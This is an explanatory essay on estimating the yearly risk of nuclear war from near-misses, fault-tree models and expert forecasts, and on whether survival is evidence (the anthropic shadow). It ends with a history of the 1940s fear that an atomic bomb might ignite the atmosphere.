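Turchin's high risk figure comes from the hidden near-misses, not from his ratio. If 1 in 100 near-misses leads to war, 12 near-misses in 80 years give a risk of only 0.15 per cent a year, much less than the uniform prior gives. But in a reply to a commenter, Turchin guesses that we know of only one nuclear near-miss in ten, which would turn 12 into 120 and raise the risk to 1.5 per cent a year. The chance of getting through all 120 without a war would then be 0.99 to the power of 120, or about 30 per cent, so we would have been fairly lucky, but the outcome would not be improbable.

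If the probability that a near-miss leads to war is held fixed, every hidden near-miss adds to the estimated risk. But the hidden near-misses also ended without a war, which is evidence about that probability. If there had been 1,000 near-misses, each with a 1 in 100 chance of leading to war, the chance of avoiding war every time would have been about 1 in 23,000. It would be more reasonable to conclude that 1 in 100 was too high for incidents of that kind.

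It is also unclear which ratio applies to nuclear weapons. Turchin chooses the low end of the range because the kinds of near-miss that most often turn into accidents will contribute most to the total. This is true of a mixture of dangers, but it doesn't show that nuclear alarms are one of those kinds. Industries define near-misses differently, and one commenter suggests that people take more care when a mistake would be disastrous. The same commenter tried several plausible inputs and got chances of nuclear winter in a century ranging from 0.2 to 63 per cent.

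### Models of the path to war

Breaking the path to war into steps makes better use of the historical record, because some of the steps have happened. Baum and colleagues describe a 2008 model by the engineer Martin Hellman of a Russian-American war that grows out of a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis. The model multiplies four quantities: the yearly rate of events that could start such a crisis, the chance that such an event does start one, the chance that the crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon, and the chance that this grows into full-scale war.

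Hellman took the first two inputs from history. He counted three possible initiating events in about 50 years, or 0.06 a year, and one of the three became a crisis. He had no historical data for the last two inputs, so he gave each a range of 10 to 50 per cent. Multiplying the four inputs gives a probability of between 0.02 and 0.5 per cent a year. Baum and colleagues object that the historical inputs needed ranges too, since a slightly different history might have contained one initiating event or five.

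*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) models a single danger in more detail, in which American or Russian leaders mistake a false alarm for an attack and launch a nuclear attack in response. It uses a fault tree, a diagram that works back from a disaster to the combinations of failures that could cause it, and treats false alarms as random events with a steady average rate.

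The tree follows the American warning procedure. A signal from one sensor system leads to a missile display conference, where operators investigate it. If a different kind of sensor supports the warning, they call a threat assessment conference. A warning that still looks credible goes to a missile attack conference, where officers brief the president, who decides whether to launch. In the model, a warning from one kind of sensor can go further during a crisis if operators cannot resolve it in time.

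According to American figures, the United States held between 43 and 255 display conferences a year from 1977 to 1983, and either none or two threat assessment conferences a year. It is not publicly known to have held an attack conference. Barrett and colleagues classify Petrov's alarm as roughly equivalent to a threat assessment conference that went no further, and the Norwegian rocket of 1995 as roughly equivalent to an attack conference. They estimated that the United States and Russia would most likely have about one crisis every 50 years, and at most three in that time, each lasting 13 to 30 days. At the average American rate, each country would hold about eight display conferences during a three-week crisis.

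The danger from an alarm depends heavily on how much time there is to resolve it. The model assumes that operators need between one and six minutes on average to resolve a first alarm. If the average is 3.5 minutes, only about 1 alarm in 70 will still be unresolved after 15 minutes, which is roughly how long leaders might have to respond to a missile from another continent. But a missile from a submarine close to the coast can leave them almost no time, so nearly every alarm would still be unresolved when they had to choose.

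The model's mean estimate is a 2 per cent chance each year of a launch in response to a false alarm, and the median is 0.9 per cent. The 90 per cent interval runs from 0.02 to 7 per cent. About half of the mean comes from calm periods, so if leaders never believed an alarm outside a crisis, the mean would fall to 1 per cent and the median to 0.3 per cent.

These results depend on how Barrett and colleagues handled steps that had never failed. They used the same uniform prior as in the example of the 12 near-misses. Their *Appendix and Supplement* (2013) has only one case of a leader's response in calm times, the Norwegian rocket, which combined with the prior gives a mean launch probability of 1 in 3. They had no cases for a crisis, so they used the prior alone, which has a mean of 1 in 2.

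A simplified version of the calculation for calm periods shows how much this matters. Suppose that serious alarms came at a steady rate over the 37 years the model covers, and that none led to an attack conference. With the uniform prior, the yearly rate of alarms multiplied by the chance that an alarm leads to a conference is close to 1 in 37, almost regardless of how many alarms there were. Multiplying by the 1 in 3 chance of launch gives about 0.9 per cent a year. That figure depends mostly on the length of the record and on ignorance about what leaders would do, and very little on the alarms themselves.

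For the same reason, the model's estimate falls less than proportionally when Barrett and colleagues assume fewer false alarms. With fewer past alarms, there is less evidence that alarms usually don't escalate. But if a better sensor halved the number of false alarms and nothing else changed, the actual risk from them would also halve.

A launch probability of 1 in 3 looks far too high for the Norwegian rocket, given how far that alarm was from leading to a launch. The model also uses the same fault tree for both countries, which assumes that Russian procedures closely resemble American ones. If Podvig is right that Soviet leaders would have waited for explosions before launching, the figure is too high for them too. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that they probably overestimated some of the probabilities, but add that the model leaves out many possible failures and so may underestimate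 the total risk.

They are more confident about comparisons between policies. Moving both countries' missile submarines far from each other's coasts would cut the median from 0.9 to 0.3 per cent, because leaders would have more time to decide. Keeping both forces at lower alert half of the time would cut the risk by about half. An error in the launch probability would affect the estimates before and after a policy change in much the same way, so the proportional reduction is more reliable than either estimate.

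Baum and colleagues later extended the approach to 14 scenarios. They divide these into wars that a state starts deliberately in response to a threat, and wars it starts because it wrongly thinks it is already under nuclear attack. For each type, they multiply the rate of dangerous events by the chance that one leads to a first strike. International tension can raise both, so if it tripled both the rate of false alarms and the chance that leaders acted on one, the risk of war by mistake would rise ninefold. They don't give a probability because they think it would require too much guesswork. Bennett also doubts that case studies will produce a single clear estimate.

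### Asking experts and forecasters

Another approach is to ask people to estimate the risk by weighing all the evidence. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024), published by the Forecasting Research Institute, reports a survey of 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting contests. Respondents estimated the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within some five-year period before 2045. The median expert said 5 per cent and the median superforecaster 1 per cent, or roughly 0.25 and 0.05 per cent a year. Members of the public said 10 per cent.

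The median expert spent about seven and a half hours on the two surveys, and the median superforecaster about thirteen. Participants with higher estimates cited conflicts between nuclear powers, the spread of nuclear weapons, new military technology and the weakening of arms control. Those with lower estimates cited deterrence, rational leaders, better safety mechanisms and the absence of nuclear use since 1945. Some of them added that killing 10 million people would take an extensive nuclear exchange that targeted cities.

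Williams and colleagues also asked how likely a mistaken counterattack was before 2030, using a definition from Barrett's earlier work, which allows a closer comparison with the fault tree. The experts' median of 1.3 per cent works out at roughly 0.2 per cent a year, and the superforecasters' 0.1 per cent at less than 0.02 per cent a year. The fault tree's median for the United States and Russia alone is about four times the experts' annual figure and about fifty times the superforecasters'.

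Experts would triple their estimate of the chance of a nuclear catastrophe if they knew that such a mistaken attack was going to happen, and quadruple it if they knew a deliberate one was. An accidental explosion would leave the median estimate unchanged, though about 15 per cent of participants would lower theirs because they thought the shock might lead governments to reduce the danger.

Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions whose answers soon became known. Nobody has a record of forecasting nuclear wars, so a good score on elections and ceasefires is only indirect evidence of skill here. Their estimates are also inconsistent across surveys. In 2022, another group of superforecasters gave a yearly chance of 0.05 to 0.06 per cent that nuclear weapons would kill at least a tenth of humanity. The 2024 group gave about the same chance to 10 million deaths, even though a war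 that killed a tenth of humanity would far exceed that threshold.

### Why the estimates differ so much

The estimates disagree partly because they cover different events, such as a terrorist bomb, a single nuclear shot at sea, or a war that kills hundreds of millions. The table converts the main estimates into yearly figures.

| Estimate | Event | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| Worked example with 12 near-misses | Any nuclear war | 1.1% |
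| Hellman's inputs, 2008 | Full-scale Russian-American war from a Cuba-type crisis | 0.02–0.5% |
| Barrett and colleagues | American or Russian launch on a false alarm | Median 0.9%; 90% interval 0.02–7% |
| Nuclear experts, 1997 | Nuclear weapons used in combat | 0.7% |
| Security experts, 2005 | A nuclear attack anywhere, including by terrorists | 2.2% |
| Catastrophe experts, 2022 | At least a tenth of humanity killed | 0.11% |
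| Williams and colleagues, experts | More than 10 million killed | 0.25% |
| Williams and colleagues, superforecasters | More than 10 million killed | 0.05% |

Barrett and colleagues suspect that the design of US senator Richard Lugar's 2005 survey led respondents towards high answers.

But people disagree widely even about the same event. In March 2022, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon exploding over London in the following month. The highest estimate was about 4 million times the lowest. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025), which cites that exercise, describes a more systematic test. At three workshops in 2024, 36 experts and forecasters considered imaginary crises in 2029 between the United States and North Korea, Russia or China. Each crisis had already killed 25 people. Participants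 estimated the chance of it crossing each of five thresholds: 100 more deaths, a nuclear alert by the adversary, nuclear use in the region, American nuclear use, and a nuclear strike on a US state.

For one Chinese scenario, participants' estimates of the probability of a strike on a US state differed by twenty orders of magnitude. If the crisis were repeated every second, such a strike would be expected after about eleven seconds by one participant's figures and after more than 2,000 times the age of the universe by another's.

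Much of this comes from multiplying the probabilities of the five steps. Someone who gives each step a 10 per cent chance arrives at 1 in 100,000, while someone who gives each step 1 per cent arrives at 1 in 10 billion. A tenfold disagreement about each step therefore becomes a 100,000-fold disagreement about the outcome. The calculation also leaves out routes that skip steps. If a crisis has even a 1 in 10,000 chance of going straight from the first deaths to a strike on a US state, that route is ten times as likely as the five-step route at 10 per cent a step.

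The participants also disagreed about which routes were most likely. On average, each participant's estimates implied a 70 to 75 per cent chance that a strike on a US state, if it happened, would come by the route they thought most likely. Yet for every scenario, the group named at least five different routes as the most likely. Participants had discussed how uncertain escalation was, but they were much more confident when they gave estimates. Nuclear specialists were no more or less pessimistic than the others, so asking only specialists would not have resolved the disagreement.

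A median can hide this disagreement. If six of ten equally credible experts put the yearly risk at 0.01 per cent and the other four put it at 2 per cent, the median is 0.01 per cent but the mean is about 0.8 per cent. A government deciding how much to spend on prevention should pay attention to the mean, because the more worried experts may be right. The superforecasters' median of 1 per cent by 2045 is therefore a poor upper limit on the risk.

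The absence of nuclear war so far is weak evidence for choosing between the estimates. If the yearly risk had been 1 per cent, the chance of 80 years without a nuclear war would have been about 45 per cent. At 0.1 per cent, it would have been about 92 per cent. The evidence therefore favours the lower figure by only about two to one, even before allowing for survivorship bias, since only survivors can examine the record. By the usual 95 per cent standard, 80 years without a nuclear war would rule out only a constant yearly risk above about 3.7 per cent.

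Leaders have to make decisions before the disagreement is resolved. The Carnegie Endowment reports that Antony Blinken, then US secretary of state, said early in 2025 that even a rise in the chance of Russian nuclear use from 5 to 15 per cent had been very serious. Such worries partly explain why the US government was reluctant to send Ukraine long-range weapons. Judging how much an action would change the risk in a particular crisis, as Blinken did, does not require agreement about the average risk over 80 years.

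### Whether past rates still apply

All the estimates based on history assume that the future will resemble some part of the past. Barrett's *False Alarms, True Dangers?*, written for the research organisation RAND, gave two reasons why nuclear war between the United States and Russia might seem remote after the Cold War. Their arsenals had shrunk from their peaks, and neither country was actively threatening the other with war. Both reasons have weakened since Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

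New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads until its limits ended in February 2026. Their end should have little immediate effect on the rate of false alarms, because it does not make satellites more likely to mistake sunlight for a missile. But it could gradually raise the chance that a false alarm leads to war. Without agreed limits and data exchanges, each side has to guess more about the other's forces, and a frightened government is more likely to believe a warning. Some of this information was lost before the limits ended, since inspections stopped in 2020 and Russia suspended its participation in 2023.

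For decades China kept a small nuclear force that it expected to use only after absorbing an attack. The US Defense Department estimated in 2024 that China had more than 600 warheads and would have more than 1,000 by 2030. It also described Chinese work on early-warning satellites, radars and missile silos that would allow launch on warning. If China adopts that policy, a false alarm in its system could start a war, which was hardly possible before. New warning systems may also be particularly prone to unfamiliar errors, as the Soviet satellites were in 1983.

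A third large arsenal also makes crises harder to interpret, because three nuclear powers form three pairs of potential enemies instead of one. If Russia raised its alert because of an American exercise, China might see the Russian and American movements and raise its own. The risk does not necessarily triple, because the pairs have different disputes, and Russia and China are on good terms. Hellman's model and the fault tree cover only the United States and Russia, so neither can represent an alarm that spreads among three countries.

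Better sensors should reduce the risk by producing fewer false alarms and resolving them sooner. But officers who have never seen a modern system give a false alarm may find it harder to doubt a warning than Soviet officers did in 1983. The safest improvement is therefore an independent check that can contradict the first warning, as American radars did in 1979.

There is no good way yet to quantify these changes. Williams and colleagues finished their survey in August 2024, before the fighting between India and Pakistan in 2025 and the end of the New START limits. Its participants had anticipated part of the change, since those with higher estimates already cited weaker arms control. The median expert also expected a Chinese invasion of Taiwan to double the risk of nuclear catastrophe, and gave such an invasion a 25 per cent chance by 2030. The Carnegie workshops compared the danger of crises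 with China, Russia and North Korea, but participants' answers varied so widely that no difference was close to statistically significant.

*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) offers a more recent, qualitative judgement about wars between great powers in general. It rejects the idea that the absence of such a war during the Cold War shows that the risk was low. It considers it somewhat likely that smaller wars will pose a greater risk of starting one, partly because autonomous weapons leave less time for decisions, but it leaves open whether AI might help governments manage crises as much as it hinders them.

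Even a large change in the yearly risk since 2024 would be hard to detect from the existing estimates. If the risk had doubled, the experts' figure would rise from 0.25 to 0.5 per cent, and the fault tree's median from 0.9 to 1.8 per cent. Both increases are much smaller than the uncertainty in the original estimates.

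## Whether survivors can learn from having survived

Eighty years without a nuclear war is weak evidence about the yearly risk. It would be even weaker if nobody could have survived such a war to examine the record. A catastrophe that killed everyone would leave nobody to record it, so historians on a safe planet and on a dangerous one would both find no such catastrophe in their past. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because people can observe only the outcomes that leave observers.

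In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) pointed out that a species can only ever observe that it has survived so far. They were writing about disasters that might destroy the whole planet, but some people reason about the Cold War in the same way and conclude that its peaceful end is no evidence of how dangerous it was.

### The anthropic shadow

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, worked out how large the bias could be. Their simplest model has one possible disaster, such as the eruption of a supervolcano. It happens with probability P, and if it happens, humanity survives with probability Q. People exist today either because there was no eruption, which has probability 1 − P, or because there was one and they survived it, which has probability PQ. Among the histories that still contain people, the share with an eruption is

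PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

If P is 1 in 2 and Q is 1 in 10, that share is 0.05 / 0.55, or 1 in 11. The true chance of an eruption is then 5.5 times the frequency in the survivors' histories. This ratio grows without limit as Q falls towards zero, so Ćirković and colleagues think we should have "no confidence" in estimates, based on history, of the chance of events that would certainly have killed everyone.

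The anthropic shadow is the range of catastrophes too deadly and too recent for any living observer to have in their past. For example, nobody could find the crater of a 100-kilometre asteroid that struck within the last million years, because after such an impact nobody would be here to look. Researchers can still estimate the risk of such events from evidence that does not depend on the Earth's survival, such as telescope counts of asteroids and the rate at which stars explode in other galaxies.

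### Whether one's own survival is evidence

Ćirković and colleagues' arithmetic is correct, but critics dispute what follows from it. Survivors know the record and want to estimate the chance of an eruption. Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that the factor of 5.5 instead gives the number of eruptions they should expect to find if they already know the true chance.

Thomas argues that two effects cancel out for survivors. The frequency of deadly events they observe is likely to be lower than the true frequency, because they could only observe a history they survived. But their survival is also evidence that such events are rare, because a long history is much more probable in a safe world. Someone who corrects only for the first effect neglects a base rate, like a doctor who interprets a test result without asking how common the disease is.

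The blog essay *Against Anthropic Shadow* illustrates this with a disaster that kills nobody but may permanently turn the sky from blue to green. People who still have a blue sky will, on average, have had fewer disasters than the true rate implies. Yet they do not need to adjust their estimate of the rate upwards, because a blue sky is a sign that disasters are rare.

A defender of the anthropic shadow can reply that people would be around to see a green sky, but nobody observes their own extinction. Thomas answers with Jill, a Martian whose existence does not depend on what happens on Earth. She learns that Earth has gone many generations without a fatal eruption and reasonably concludes that fatal eruptions are rare. Jack, who lives on Earth, knows everything Jill knows about its history. The only relevant difference is that he knows he is Jack, and Thomas sees no reason why that should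 make his estimate differ from Jill's.

What we can learn from our survival depends largely on how we came to observe it. A researcher who seeks out ten living centenarians learns nothing about their diet from the fact that none has had a fatal heart attack. If she had instead chosen ten young people at random and all of them had reached 100, she would have learned a lot. Defenders of the anthropic shadow think we are like the first group, since only a surviving planet could contain us. Thomas thinks that we discover that people have survived this long, and that we should treat this fact like any other evidence.

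Each side needs an assumption about how an observer should reason. One way to defend the shadow is to take one's own existence for granted, so that it could never be surprising. Another is to reason as if one were a random member of some group of observers, called a reference class. *Against Anthropic Shadow* finds that this second approach produces the shadow only if there are many inhabited planets and the class contains only people at the same point in their planet's history. This class is narrow, and it is unclear what "the same point" would mean for an alien species.

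Thomas assumes that people should match their beliefs to known chances in ordinary situations, without first working out how each outcome would change the number of people. He expects this assumption to be controversial. Some other critics use the self-indication assumption, which treats one's own existence as evidence for worlds with more observers. This also removes the shadow, but it oddly favours crowded universes before anyone has observed what the universe is like.

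Whether survival counts as evidence can affect decisions. *Against Anthropic Shadow* describes a game of Russian roulette with two guns, one that fires 999 times in 1,000 and one that fires once in 1,000. A player picks a gun at random, survives the first round and has to play again. If her survival were no evidence, she would have no reason to prefer either gun. But a player who keeps the same gun has about an even chance of living through both rounds, while one who switches has about 1 chance in 1,000, because she must use the dangerous gun once. This is a strong reason for anyone who plans to act on a risk estimate to side with the critics.

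### A safe world and a dangerous one

The size of the possible bias also depends on how many people a catastrophe would kill. In a simple example, many planets like ours are either all safe, with a 1 per cent yearly chance of nuclear war, or all dangerous, with a 5 per cent chance. After 80 years, about 45 per cent of the planets would have avoided war if they were safe, and about 1.7 per cent if they were dangerous. Without any selection effect, 80 years of peace would therefore favour the safe case over the dangerous one by about 27 to 1.

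Now suppose that a war leaves a planet with half the people it would otherwise have had. For every 100 people who would have been alive without any wars, the safe planets have about 45 with no war in their past and 28 who live after one. About 62 per cent of the people alive on safe planets therefore have no war in their past, compared with only about 3.25 per cent on the dangerous planets. Someone who takes it for granted that they are alive, and sees no past war, should favour the safe world by 62 to 3.25, or about 19 to 1.

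If a war leaves a tenth of the people alive, the ratio falls to about 6 to 1. If it kills everyone, anyone alive sees a clean record in either world, so the record is no evidence of which world they are in.

The table also shows the critics' correction. More people are alive on the safe planets, so being alive is some evidence for the safe world. Multiplying the two ratios always gives 27 to 1.

| People left after a war | Evidence from seeing no war, if one takes being alive for granted | Evidence from being alive | Both together |
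|---|---|---|---|
| All | 27 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 27 to 1 |
| Half | 19 to 1 | 1.4 to 1 | 27 to 1 |
| A tenth | 6 to 1 | 4.4 to 1 | 27 to 1 |
| None | 1 to 1 | 27 to 1 | 27 to 1 |

Even if the critics are wrong, the shadow changes the estimate very little unless a war would kill nearly everyone. Someone who first thought the two worlds equally likely would have estimated the yearly risk at 3 per cent. Without the shadow, 80 years of peace would lower that to about 1.1 per cent. With the shadow, the estimate would fall to 1.2 per cent if a war would leave half the people alive, and to 1.6 per cent if it would leave a tenth. It would stay at 3 per cent only if a war would leave nobody alive.

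*Anthropic Arguments and MAD* (2013), a blog post on mutually assured destruction, makes the same point about the Cold War. A nuclear war would have killed enormous numbers of people but left many alive, so its absence is still some evidence that deterrence worked. According to *Extinction of the human species*, to end the species a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone, across the wide range of environments people live in.

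A war would probably destroy many cities with universities, so the number of people who could study the record might fall by a larger proportion than the population. That would make the lower rows of the table more relevant, but some evidence would remain.

If nuclear war usually leaves survivors, people in a dangerous world should expect to be among them. On the dangerous planets, about 97 per cent of the living would have a nuclear war in their past if a war left half the people alive, and about 86 per cent if it left a tenth. *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math* credits Michael Vassar with a similar point, that the shadow argument would lead us to expect traces of past nuclear wars, which we do not find.

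A selection effect would also fail to explain what kept the peace. *Anthropics doesn't explain why the Cold War stayed Cold* compares this kind of explanation to telling someone drenched by a sprinkler that if they were dry, they wouldn't be asking why they were wet. That is true, but it doesn't tell them who turned on the sprinkler. To find out whether safeguards or luck ended the Cuban missile crisis, any historian, human or Martian, would have to examine what happened aboard the ships and in the two capitals.

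### Why near-misses are less affected

This bias affects the record of near-misses much less than the record of wars, because a near-miss leaves everyone alive to describe it. In the worst case, any nuclear war would kill everyone, so survivors would see only the near-misses that did not become wars. If each near-miss had a 1 in 100 chance of becoming a war, survivors would record near-misses at 99 per cent of the true rate. They could therefore learn how often near-misses happen almost as well as an outsider could.

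The bias is largest for the most dangerous incidents, even in a complete archive. If some kind of incident led to war half the time, survivors would see it at half its true rate.

The shadow, if it exists, would mainly distort estimates of the conversion probability. Survivors of an all-or-nothing danger always find that every near-miss ended harmlessly, whether each one had a 1 in 1,000 or a 1 in 2 chance of leading to war. Someone who accepts the shadow therefore can't use the harmless endings to estimate that chance. But they can still test the barriers, because the results would not depend on how many other worlds had been destroyed. Engineers could test, for example, how easily a stray current would close the kind of switch that stopped the Goldsboro bomb.

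A single nuclear torpedo or battlefield weapon would have left almost everyone alive to record it, so the absence of any such attack since 1945 is nearly unbiased evidence about the risk of limited nuclear use. It is weaker evidence about the risk of a full exchange, which could begin without a limited attack.

### What humanity's long survival can show

Humanity has a much longer record of surviving natural dangers. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used it to limit the chance of extinction from all natural causes together, including any that nobody has discovered. If the yearly extinction rate is a constant μ, the chance of lasting at least t years is

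e^(−μt)

*Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes were 1 in 87,000, the chance of surviving that long would be about one in ten, and at 1 in 14,000 it would be about one in a million. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore conclude that the natural risk is likely below 1 in 87,000 a year and almost certainly below 1 in 14,000. If they count the roughly two million years of the genus *Homo*, the likely limit falls to 1 in 870,000.

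Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also considered whether a selection effect could explain humanity's long survival. Perhaps science takes so long to develop that any species able to ask the question has a long past. They modelled this in four ways. When science arises through a single chance step, their limits on the extinction rate rise by less than a factor of two, however rare the step is. This is because, if species usually died out within 1,000 years, the few that developed science would have done so unusually early and would have short histories. The limits fail only if developing science early is almost impossible, which they consider implausible. Thomas thinks they need not concede even this exception, because humanity also had to survive the long period before science developed.

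Other species provide a check on estimates based on human survival, because we can study them however long they lasted. *Homo erectus* survived for more than 1.7 million years. Even a high estimate of the typical extinction rate for mammals is about 1 in 560,000 a year, well within the limits based on humanity's 200,000 years of survival.

The Toba eruption in Sumatra about 74,000 years ago may have been a natural near-miss. Ćirković and colleagues thought it might have reduced humanity to around 1,000 people, but Snyder-Beattie and colleagues are more doubtful. Archaeologists have found that people in South Africa thrived before and after the eruption, and most other great apes show no sign of a population collapse at that time. If Toba had made human survival very improbable, it should have harmed those apes too.

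This calculation puts no upper limit on the risks that humans have created, because it covers only dangers that have stayed constant or declined, and nobody faced nuclear weapons before 1945. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues give the example of the Cuban crisis, when Kennedy estimated the chance of war as at least 1 in 3. If even 1 nuclear war in 1,000 caused extinction, the risk that year would have been at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times their most cautious limit. That year was exceptional and the 1 in 1,000 figure is only an assumption, but the example shows how easily a human-made risk could exceed the natural one.

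People can also make natural dangers worse. Air travel can spread a disease that would once have stayed local, and a government might mistake a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack. The limit also applies only to extinction. For most of those 200,000 years humanity had no large states or industries to lose, so its survival is little evidence about the risk of collapse.

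## The fear that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere

Humanity's long survival is weak evidence about dangers that people have only just created. The physicists designing the first atomic bomb faced such a danger in 1942, when Edward Teller suggested that the explosion might start a nuclear reaction in the air and burn the whole atmosphere. Nobody had produced temperatures on Earth as high as the bomb would, so they had to rely on calculation.

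The fear was unfounded, but the first test went ahead before anyone had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. The episode is therefore useful evidence about how people decide that an unfamiliar danger is small enough to accept.

### From Berkeley to the first test

In July 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the Los Alamos laboratory, gathered a small group of theorists at Berkeley. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) lists Edward Teller, Hans Bethe and Emil Konopinski among them. Besides the fission bomb, which splits heavy nuclei, they were already considering a bomb that would use the heat of fission to fuse deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Teller asked whether the same heat might fuse the nitrogen in the air.

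Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* includes a 1991 interview in which Bethe described what followed. Oppenheimer called it a terrible possibility and went to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Bethe meanwhile worked out how likely two nitrogen nuclei were to get close enough to react, and found it "incredibly unlikely". He thought this convinced Teller very quickly, and Oppenheimer as soon as he returned.

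Oppenheimer took a train to Michigan, where Compton had a lakeside holiday house. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) dates the trip to the summer of 1942, which fits Bethe's account and the date of the Berkeley meeting. The science magazine Nautilus dates it to July 1943 and says he left from Los Alamos. In his memoir, *Atomic Quest*, Compton recalled that he and Oppenheimer had decided they needed further experiments to confirm that a runaway reaction would not happen.

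Teller later gave the problem to Konopinski at Los Alamos, who worked it out in more detail. The two men apparently wrote a report in 1943, but it remains unpublished, so it is hard to tell how much of the final argument existed before the test.

The experiments were not done in time, and Wiescher and Langanke point out that nobody had data on how readily the relevant nuclei fuse. They conclude that the scientists could not rule out ignition. Bethe, however, remembered having no doubt that ignition was impossible. At the Trinity test, on 16 July 1945 in the New Mexico desert, he worried only that the initiator, a part he had helped to design, would fail and the bomb would fizzle.

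These two views can be reconciled. The missing data concerned how often nitrogen nuclei fuse when they collide very hard. Bethe was confident mainly because of the low temperature of the air around a bomb. At that temperature, almost no nuclei would collide hard enough for the missing data to matter.

Enrico Fermi offered bets that day on whether the test would set the atmosphere on fire, which Bethe took as a joke to relieve the tension. James Conant, a chemist who helped to run the bomb project, saw a flash so large and long that for a moment he thought the atmosphere had ignited, a possibility that people near him had been joking about minutes earlier. This doesn't show that Conant had expected a disaster, but the calculation had evidently reassured the theorists more than some of the people who had only heard about it.

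### What the scientists wrote afterwards

Much of the confident language about the danger dates from after the test, when everyone knew the outcome. In October 1945 Teller assured Fermi in a letter that there was "not the remotest possibility" of a hydrogen bomb igniting the atmosphere. He added that the risk had been greater at the first test, because the scientists had then relied on longer extrapolations from known facts. Teller wanted to build the hydrogen bomb, so he had a reason to play up the earlier uncertainty to make the new weapon look safe by comparison. His account still carries some weight, because he had raised the question himself and was writing only three months after Trinity.

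In March 1946 the US Navy was preparing to test atomic bombs at sea, and some scientists worried that the bombs might ignite the ocean. Bethe (1946) replied in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that no bomb yet built or designed could ignite air, water or earth.

Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin set out the detailed case in a secret report, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (LA-602). The report is dated August 1946, thirteen months after Trinity. Some retellings place it six months before the test, which makes it look like a formal safety clearance. The wartime reasoning was probably similar, but nobody has shown that every step had been worked out by July 1945.

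The official history of Los Alamos (Hawkins, Truslow and Smith, 1961, in *Manhattan District History*) has the same limitation. According to its title page, David Hawkins and his co-authors wrote it in 1946 and 1947. It is often quoted for its verdict that "science and common sense" had ruled out igniting the atmosphere.

### Why the air does not burn

Atomic nuclei repel each other because they are positively charged. To fuse, they must either collide fast enough to overcome the repulsion or tunnel through it, a quantum effect that becomes extremely rare at low speeds. Nuclei move faster in hotter gas. When two nitrogen nuclei fuse, the fragments fly off with extra energy and heat the surrounding air. The reaction could spread only if each newly heated region gained energy from fusion faster than it lost energy.

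The hot region loses most of its energy as radiation. At such temperatures air consists of bare nuclei and loose electrons. The nuclei pass some of their energy to the electrons, which give off X-rays when a nucleus deflects them. Air is so transparent to these X-rays that they escape from the hot region instead of heating it.

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller compared the two rates in what they called the safety factor:

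safety factor = rate of energy loss ÷ rate of energy gain

"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" calculates the ratio of the energy that radiation would remove to the energy that fusion would add. If the ratio is above 1, the reaction dies out. The calculated ratio falls as the temperature rises, but only to a minimum of about 1.6.

A safety factor of 1.6 is lower than engineers often use for bridges, but Konopinski and his colleagues reached it by deliberately "exaggerating the dangers" wherever they were unsure. They assumed that nitrogen nuclei always fused if they collided hard enough to touch, and that each fusion released 17.7 million electronvolts, the most that any likely reaction could give. They also assumed that all of this energy first heated other nuclei instead of going straight to the electrons, which would have radiated it away.

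The safety factor was also lowest at a temperature far beyond that of any bomb, more than 100 billion degrees. Bethe estimated in 1946 that a bomb heated the air or water around it to about 1 million degrees, because most of its weight was inert material that absorbed heat. The air would have had to be roughly 100,000 times hotter to reach that minimum.

A bomb would also have had to heat a great deal of air. The fastest fragments from nitrogen fusion would travel about 57 metres before losing their energy, so most would escape a much smaller fireball into cold air. Heating a sphere of air with that radius to the critical temperature would take all the energy from the complete fission of roughly 1,500 tonnes of bomb material. Konopinski and his colleagues thought that at most 1 per cent of a bomb's energy would be available to heat the air. The Trinity bomb fissioned about a kilogram, so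 it was too small by a factor of about 150 million. If the reaction produced only heavier fragments, which stop within about 7 metres, the sphere would hold about 500 times less air, but the bomb would still have been too small by a factor of hundreds of thousands.

Faster cooling would have been another obstacle, even for a bomb of that size, because X-rays leaving a very large ball of hot air would collide with fast electrons and take energy from them. Physicists call these collisions Compton scattering, after Arthur Compton, whom Oppenheimer had gone to see.

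Many scientists asked Bethe why the sun can sustain nuclear reactions if air and water can't. He explained that radiation takes a very long time to escape the sun, so its centre stays hot, while a small fireball surrounded by cold air or water loses its heat almost at once. The sun also burns slowly. At the 20 million degrees that physicists then assumed for its centre, its carbon would take millions of years to react, which Bethe estimated was at least a hundred trillion times too slow for an explosion.

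At the end of LA-602, Konopinski, Marvin and Teller nevertheless admitted a "distant possibility that some other less simple mode of burning may maintain itself". They also warned that a reaction that stopped within a few hundred metres might still cause a worldwide disaster through its shock and radioactivity. They considered it unreasonable to expect nitrogen fusion to spread, but called further work highly desirable because of "the complexity of the argument and the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations".

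That work came in the early 1950s, when the Oak Ridge laboratory in Tennessee built an accelerator to measure how readily nitrogen, oxygen and other nuclei fuse. One of the physicists, Alexander Zucker, later said that nobody had told him directly why the data mattered, for security reasons. According to Wiescher and Langanke, the measurements showed that nitrogen fuses less readily than Teller and his colleagues had assumed.

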